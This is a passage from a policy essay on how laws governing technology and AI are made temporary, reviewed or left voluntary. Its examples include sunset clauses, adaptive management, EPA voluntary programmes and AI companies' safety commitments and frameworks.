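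In December 2025, the European Commission proposed another extension of the exemption. The European Parliament agreed to one in March 2026, but only until August 2027 and excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The vote was 458 to 103, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states, then failed. On 26 March, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption lapsed after 3 April.

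Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue scanning, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports. They had lost the exemption that protected them and were evidently willing to bear the legal risk. A smaller company with fewer lawyers might have stopped.

In July, Parliament voted again to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats, and the Council adopted the extension on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation* (2026). At that stage of EU lawmaking, the Council must either accept Parliament's amendments or negotiate a joint text, so the adopted regulation probably includes the exclusion. The derogation now expires on 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

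Parliament used the deadline to argue for limits on an intrusive practice, much as critics of Section 702 had. As a result, companies scanned messages without the exemption for more than three months. The deadline has not visibly sped up the permanent law, since both institutions know they can extend the temporary one.

### State AI laws with end dates

California's AB 1215 banned police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance on body-camera footage for three years from January 2020. Its supporters worried that the technology would misidentify people and that cameras meant to hold officers to account would be used to track the public. A 2022 bill to make the ban permanent failed, and the ban lapsed on 1 January 2023. A bill to restore it failed the following year.

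When the ban lapsed, people lost a protection and got no replacement. The ban was also a poor example of legislation as an experiment. While it kept California's police from using the technology on their cameras, nobody could observe how it performed there, and the Act did not commission a study from anyone else. At the deadline, legislators had little more local evidence than they had started with. Legislators can learn from a temporary ban only if somebody collects evidence from places without one, or if the ban allows controlled trials.

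Utah's 2024 AI Policy Act combined a sunset clause with a state office to study AI. The Act required some businesses and licensed professionals to disclose their use of generative AI, and it let the office make agreements that relax rules for companies testing new products. The whole Act was due to expire in May 2025, a year after it took effect. In early 2025, the legislature postponed the expiry to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duties, so that professionals must volunteer the information mainly in sensitive dealings such as medical or financial advice. In the same session, the legislature passed a separate law on mental-health chatbots, which the office had studied.

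Of the AI laws in the table, Utah's comes closest to what Gaudet and Marchant had in mind. But the legislature had to decide after about ten months of experience, which is long enough to show that a duty is awkward to apply but too short to show whether disclosure protects anyone.

New York's limit on replacing state workers with AI expires in July 2028. The workers who benefit will need new legislation to keep it, so legislative inaction will favor any agency that wants to automate their jobs.

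### An expiry date on a bar to regulation

The draft federal bill of June 2026 would reverse those positions. It would preempt, or override, state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The expiring provision would therefore be a bar on regulation. If Congress did nothing before the three years ended, states could regulate again, and developers that wanted to keep the bar would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

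Until then, delay would favour developers, because states could not act and any new rules on model development would have to come from Congress. While Congress failed to agree on them, developers would have fewer obligations. Three years is also a long time in this field. If a danger emerged in the first year, a state could not use its own model-development laws to address it until the fourth.

The bar would also leave Congress with less evidence when deciding whether to renew it. When states regulate differently, legislators can compare the results. After three years without state rules, Congress would know how the industry had behaved without them but would have learned little about whether they work. Developers could cite any absence of disasters as a reason to renew the bar, and critics would have no regulated state to offer as a comparison.

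A temporary bar on state AI rules could become permanent, as the bar on internet access taxes did. In 1998, Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It extended the bar several times and made it permanent in 2016. AI preemption faces stronger opposition. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. A three-year term may make preemption easier to accept, but legislators should judge it partly by how likely Congress is to renew it.

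### Laws revised without a sunset

Technology laws may not need sunset clauses if legislatures can amend them quickly through the ordinary process. Two recent revisions appear to support this view.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI systems in fields such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, they instead postponed it to June 2026. In May 2026, they repealed and replaced it before its main duties took effect.

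The EU acted just as close to its own deadline. The main duties for high-risk systems under its AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported that month. The Commission had proposed the change only the previous November. The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026.

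Both cases show that ordinary amendment can be fast. The EU took about eight months, and it tightened the law with a new ban as well as loosening it. But both amendments were fast partly because the approaching start date forced legislators to decide, much as an expiry date would have. Companies facing new costs also had a strong reason to press them to act.

Colorado and the EU revised their rules under pressure before the main duties had ever applied, so neither revision was based on evidence of how those duties worked. There was evidence that companies and regulators were not ready. In Europe, for example, the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. This was a good reason to postpone the duties, but it was not evidence of whether they would have prevented discrimination or other harm, or whether their costs would have exceeded their benefits.

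Both revisions also gave relief to companies that had asked for it. People who want stricter rules may find ordinary amendment much slower. Critics of Section 702 won their main reforms when the government needed a renewal, and they still have not obtained a warrant requirement. Two laws are too few to show how far this pattern extends, and they do not show that a legislature will revisit a permanent AI law just because the technology has changed.

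### The dispute over short terms for AI rules

Supporters of sunset clauses for AI argue that AI capabilities change within months, so legislators cannot write a rule today and expect it to fit in five years. For instance, a definition based on the computing power used to train a model may soon cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. Section 702 and Utah's Act show that an expiry date can lead legislators to review and amend a law.

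Opponents of sunset clauses worry first that protections will lapse, as California's body-camera ban did. A lapse could be more serious where a law guards against a rare but very large harm, because several years without such a harm would make the law look unnecessary. As a partial remedy, a legislature could borrow from Section 702's transition rule and keep existing safety duties in force for a fixed period after the expiry date. A long period would weaken the pressure to act, however, as it has for Section 702.

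Opponents also argue that sunset clauses create uncertainty for companies. A developer may hesitate to build a compliance team or redesign its testing for a law that could expire in two years. CISA 2015 supports this objection, but much of the trouble there came from a run of extensions lasting weeks or months. Its original ten-year term was predictable for most of its length. Very short terms would increase the uncertainty and leave too little time to gather evidence. Utah's first term, for example, was long enough for a correction but not for a serious evaluation. The speed of AI development is therefore a better reason to update technical details often than to let the whole law expire every year or two. A legislature could, for example, let a regulator revise a computing threshold while the underlying duty to test a dangerous model stayed in force.

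Repeated lobbying is harder to prevent through careful drafting. Each deadline reopens negotiations over the law, and large AI companies can afford to return every time, while a small advocacy group may not be able to. Whether this weakens the law depends on what expires. When the government needed its Section 702 surveillance powers renewed, privacy groups could demand something in exchange. If a safety duty were due to expire, the companies bound by it could wait for it to lapse, and the people it protects would have to find the votes to renew it.

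## Adaptive management and soft law: how they work and how they have done

A review clause is the simplest way for a legislature to make officials revisit a law or rule without threatening to end it. Officials must re-examine the law or rule by a set date, but it stays in force whatever they find. Adaptive management also requires them to plan from the start how they will learn from the rule.

### A cycle borrowed from ecology

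The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) as a way to manage ecosystems whose response to intervention is hard to predict. The manager states a hypothesis about what a policy will do, carries out the policy, monitors the results, compares them with the hypothesis, adjusts and starts again. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) uses a six-step version in which managers must also agree on goals with the people affected and consider at least two options, one of which can be to do nothing.

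American duck hunting shows how this works in practice. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used the method to set yearly hunting limits for mallards. Biologists disagreed about whether hunters mostly kill birds that would have died anyway, and about how far crowding reduces breeding. The service turned the disagreement into competing models, each of which predicts the next spring's bird count. After the count, it updates its confidence in each model:

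new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to the observed count

Suppose two models start with equal weight, and the observed count is twice as likely under model A as under model B. Model A's weight rises to two thirds and model B's falls to one third, so the next season's limits depend more on A. Duck hunting suits the method unusually well, because one agency makes the same decision every year and gets a count each time.

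Ecologists distinguish between passive and active adaptive management. In the passive kind, managers adopt the policy that looks best and learn from its results. In the active kind, they choose some actions partly to reduce uncertainty. A regulator taking the active approach might deliberately impose different rules in different places. That would produce better evidence, but the regulator would have to justify giving some people less protection than their neighbours.

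### Why American law resists it

Ruhl's *Regulation by Adaptive Management* (2005) argues that problems such as farm runoff and invasive species need this approach because they have no single source that an agency can order to stop, and because nobody knows how the ecosystem would respond to an order.

US administrative law, however, expects an agency to reach a final decision, which people can then challenge in court. To change a final rule, the agency must normally repeat the whole rulemaking procedure and risk another lawsuit. Each round of adaptive management can therefore take as much work as the original rule, in a rulemaking process already slowed by ossification. In the concluding chapter of the book by Marchant and colleagues, Marchant quotes Ruhl's warning that agencies adopt adaptive management "at their own peril".

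Agencies adopted adaptive management anyway, at least in name. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2011) calls it "the tonic of natural resources policy". The same two scholars later read the federal court opinions on adaptive management plans published up to January 2015. *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) reports that the plans courts faulted tended to lack clear objectives, monitoring thresholds, or defined actions to take when a threshold was crossed. It calls this "AM-lite". An agency following such a plan promises to adjust later but does not commit itself to the steps that would let it learn.

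These findings soften Ruhl's earlier warning, since the courts were often asking for better adaptive management. An agency can write the adjustments into its original decision, for example by stating that a catch limit will fall by a set amount if a fish count drops below a set number. The public can then comment on the whole schedule. But this only works for changes the agency can foresee, and new technology often brings changes that agencies can't foresee. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, argue that administrative law itself has to change.

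### How often anyone completes the cycle

Even in ecology, few managers complete all the steps. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most never led to an experimental programme, and the handful that did had serious trouble with monitoring. He blames a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme.

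Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management. Only 61 claimed to put the method into practice, and these described 54 projects. Thirteen projects met the review's criteria of having published results and a model to compare them with, and even these varied widely in how many of the six steps they followed. Waterfowl management was among the few that followed all six.

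Many of the articles were essays or discussions of method, so the often-quoted figure of under 5% (61 of 1,336) is not a success rate. Thirteen out of 54 is more informative, though it misses projects whose managers never published. Walters also set a high bar by requiring a deliberate experiment, when passive learning may sometimes be enough. Still, both reviews suggest that managers find it much easier to announce an adaptive management cycle than to pay for years of monitoring.

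McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for something similar among American regulators, mainly in health, safety and the environment. To qualify, an initiative needed a prior commitment to reconsider a rule and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. Five of the 32 reported initiatives qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, the safety of drugs already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

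For more than half of the 32 programmes, the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or the changes were trivial. In other cases agencies revised rules without studying their effects. The federal road safety agency did publish a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule. Because the researchers gathered their cases informally, we cannot infer from five out of 32 what share of all programmes adapt. Still, such programmes seem rare, since the researchers found only five even though presidents from Carter to Clinton had told agencies to review their existing rules.

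Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. The researchers also suspect that companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. In the programmes that did adapt, the pressure to change usually came from outside the agency, and a separate body assessed the evidence. For instance, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but does not license aircraft.

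### Clean air and electric cars

The best American example is the five-yearly review of air quality standards. Congress added it to the Clean Air Act in 1977 as a late detail, while reconciling the House and Senate bills. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, an outside scientific committee checks their summary, and the agency's policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new standard.

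The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders. But the reviews did change standards, tightening some and relaxing others. The largest change was to the standard for airborne particles, which originally covered all suspended particles together. When research linked illness more closely to the smaller ones, the EPA moved to a standard for particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added limits for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think a major benefit of a planned review is that it gives researchers a reason to study a rule that officials might still change.

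The trouble over the ozone provisions shows that this flexibility is limited when an adaptive standard is part of a fixed statute.

California's zero-emission vehicle mandate of 1990 changed much more. The state's air regulator originally required 2% of the cars that large carmakers offered for sale in California to be emission-free from model year 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. Every two years it reviewed whether the technology was ready. In 1996 it dropped the pre-2003 targets and accepted the carmakers' agreement to put a limited number of electric cars on the road. It later let companies earn part of their credit with very clean petrol cars, and it loosened the scheme again in 2003, after carmakers had sued.

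The reviews kept the mandate workable, but they also gave carmakers less incentive to improve batteries, because a company could expect the regulator to relax a target if batteries disappointed. Carmakers also knew more about their own progress than the regulator did. The air quality reviews are less exposed to this problem because they depend on medical evidence, much of which comes from researchers the polluters do not control.

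### Updating duties in AI law

AI regulators are closer to California's position, since developers hold much of the evidence about their own models.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Review clauses in the Act as adopted in 2024 also require the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

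The EU has a rule in operation, a flow of incident reports and a fairly quick way to adjust the threshold, but no stated hypothesis that the evidence could prove wrong. The Commission could, for example, predict that models below the threshold will cause very few serious incidents, and commit to lowering the threshold if they cause more. The Act also sets no date for revisiting the threshold. The Commission is to change it when necessary, which leaves the timing to officials who have many other duties.

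California's 2025 law on frontier models schedules reviews better but gives regulators less power to adjust the rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. From 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions, including its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, need updating. The department cannot change them itself, so legislators must find time to act on its advice. The largest developers must also review their own safety frameworks every year and publish any significant change with their reasons.

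New York's RAISE Act, as amended, relies more on a regulator. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and must report annually, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's frontier law includes updating duties. All three states can learn that something has gone wrong, but like the EU, they lack a prediction to test and a planned comparison between different rules. Incident reports can show that a danger exists, but they are poor evidence of whether a particular duty reduced it.

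### What soft law promises, and the 33/50 programme

Marchant argues for soft law because it is fast and can later be turned into regulation. He adds that different bodies can try many approaches at once.

In chapter 12 of the book, Kathleen Waugh and Marchant use the American environmental record to assess voluntary programmes. The EPA launched its 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked roughly 8,100 businesses that released any of 17 priority pollutants to cut those releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies chose their own methods, and the EPA had no way to enforce a pledge. Around 1,300 facilities joined.

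Releases fell by 56% between 1988 and 1995, so the country met both targets. But the EPA counted participants and non-participants together, and it measured from 1988, three years before the programme began. Companies could also avoid a legal duty to report their releases by cutting their use of certain chemicals below a set level. Other figures suggest a steep decline was already under way. According to Ruhl, total reported releases of toxic chemicals fell by 75%, from 10.4 billion pounds in 1987 to 2.6 billion in 1995. That total covers many more chemicals and starts a year earlier, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

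Some evidence supports the programme. Participating facilities reported about 30% more activity to prevent pollution at its source for the 17 chemicals than for other chemicals. Waugh and Marchant conclude that giving companies flexibility was effective. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show how much pollution the companies would have cut anyway.

The programme supports the claim about speed, since the EPA could ask for cuts without writing a rule. It did much less for experimentation, because hundreds of companies tried their own methods but combined totals cannot show which methods worked. The programme also depended on hard law, because the EPA knew about the releases only through compulsory reporting.

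Later programmes weaken even the claim about speed. Under Project XL, which began in 1995, companies could negotiate relief from particular regulations in return for better environmental performance. An agreement took 26 months on average and cost more than $350,000 to negotiate. A pledge is quick to make when it changes no one's legal position, but bargaining over legal duties brings back much of the delay. Performance Track, launched in 2000, rewarded companies for good records and promises of further improvement. When the EPA's inspector general sampled 30 members, only two had met all their commitments.

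### Whether AI companies keep their promises

Gutierrez and Marchant's *How soft law is used in AI governance* presents a database of 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. Tech Monitor reports that about 90% of them date from 2017 to 2019, a fast pace compared with legislation. Only about 30% publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

Soft law cannot be legally enforced, so it relies on people having other incentives to comply. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) identifies this reliance as soft law's most cited weakness. Private bodies can sometimes supply the incentive. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of leading scientific journals, which require authors to show that they followed agreed standards for stem cell research. Scientists have a strong reason to comply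 because their careers depend on publication. Journals lack this leverage over AI model releases because companies don't need their permission.

The database ends before AI companies made their best-known promises. In 2023, leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would want. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights.

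A company may score zero here because it kept quiet about its security, possibly for good reasons. The scores therefore measure accountability better than conduct. Such silence is still a serious failing in a voluntary scheme, because outsiders cannot put pressure on a company for breaking a promise if they cannot tell whether it has.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks, and a few more joined later. The evaluation group METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted 12 companies with published policies. Publishing a policy is easier than following it, and the count doesn't measure whether companies follow theirs.

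### Delay or preparation

Critics of soft law argue that it delays binding rules, because companies can point to their promises and tell legislators that nothing more is needed. The American environmental programmes give this argument some support. The EPA's Common Sense Initiative of 1994 brought companies, officials and campaigners together to improve regulation in six industries. Four of its 40 projects produced recommendations for rule changes that the agency acted on. Waugh and Marchant attribute the initiative's failure partly to the fact that there was no threat of regulation if the talks produced nothing.

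By contrast, AI safety frameworks began as voluntary policies and later became legal requirements in some states. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and other developers followed. Two years later, California required the largest developers to write, publish and follow such a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks but that their reporting was inconsistent. New York and Illinois have also made such frameworks mandatory.

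Here soft law gave legislators a model that companies had already shown they could follow. It may also have delayed legislation, though nobody can observe how soon a law would have passed without it. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, when several developers already had voluntary frameworks. But his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of their use, so the veto is weak evidence that soft law caused the delay.

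The voluntary stage also shaped what the law requires. California holds a developer mainly to its own framework and sets no minimum level of safety, so a company that makes modest promises can comply by keeping them. The environmental covenants used in the Netherlands since the 1980s are more demanding. They are voluntary, but the government negotiates the pollution targets with companies, and those that sign are legally bound to meet them.
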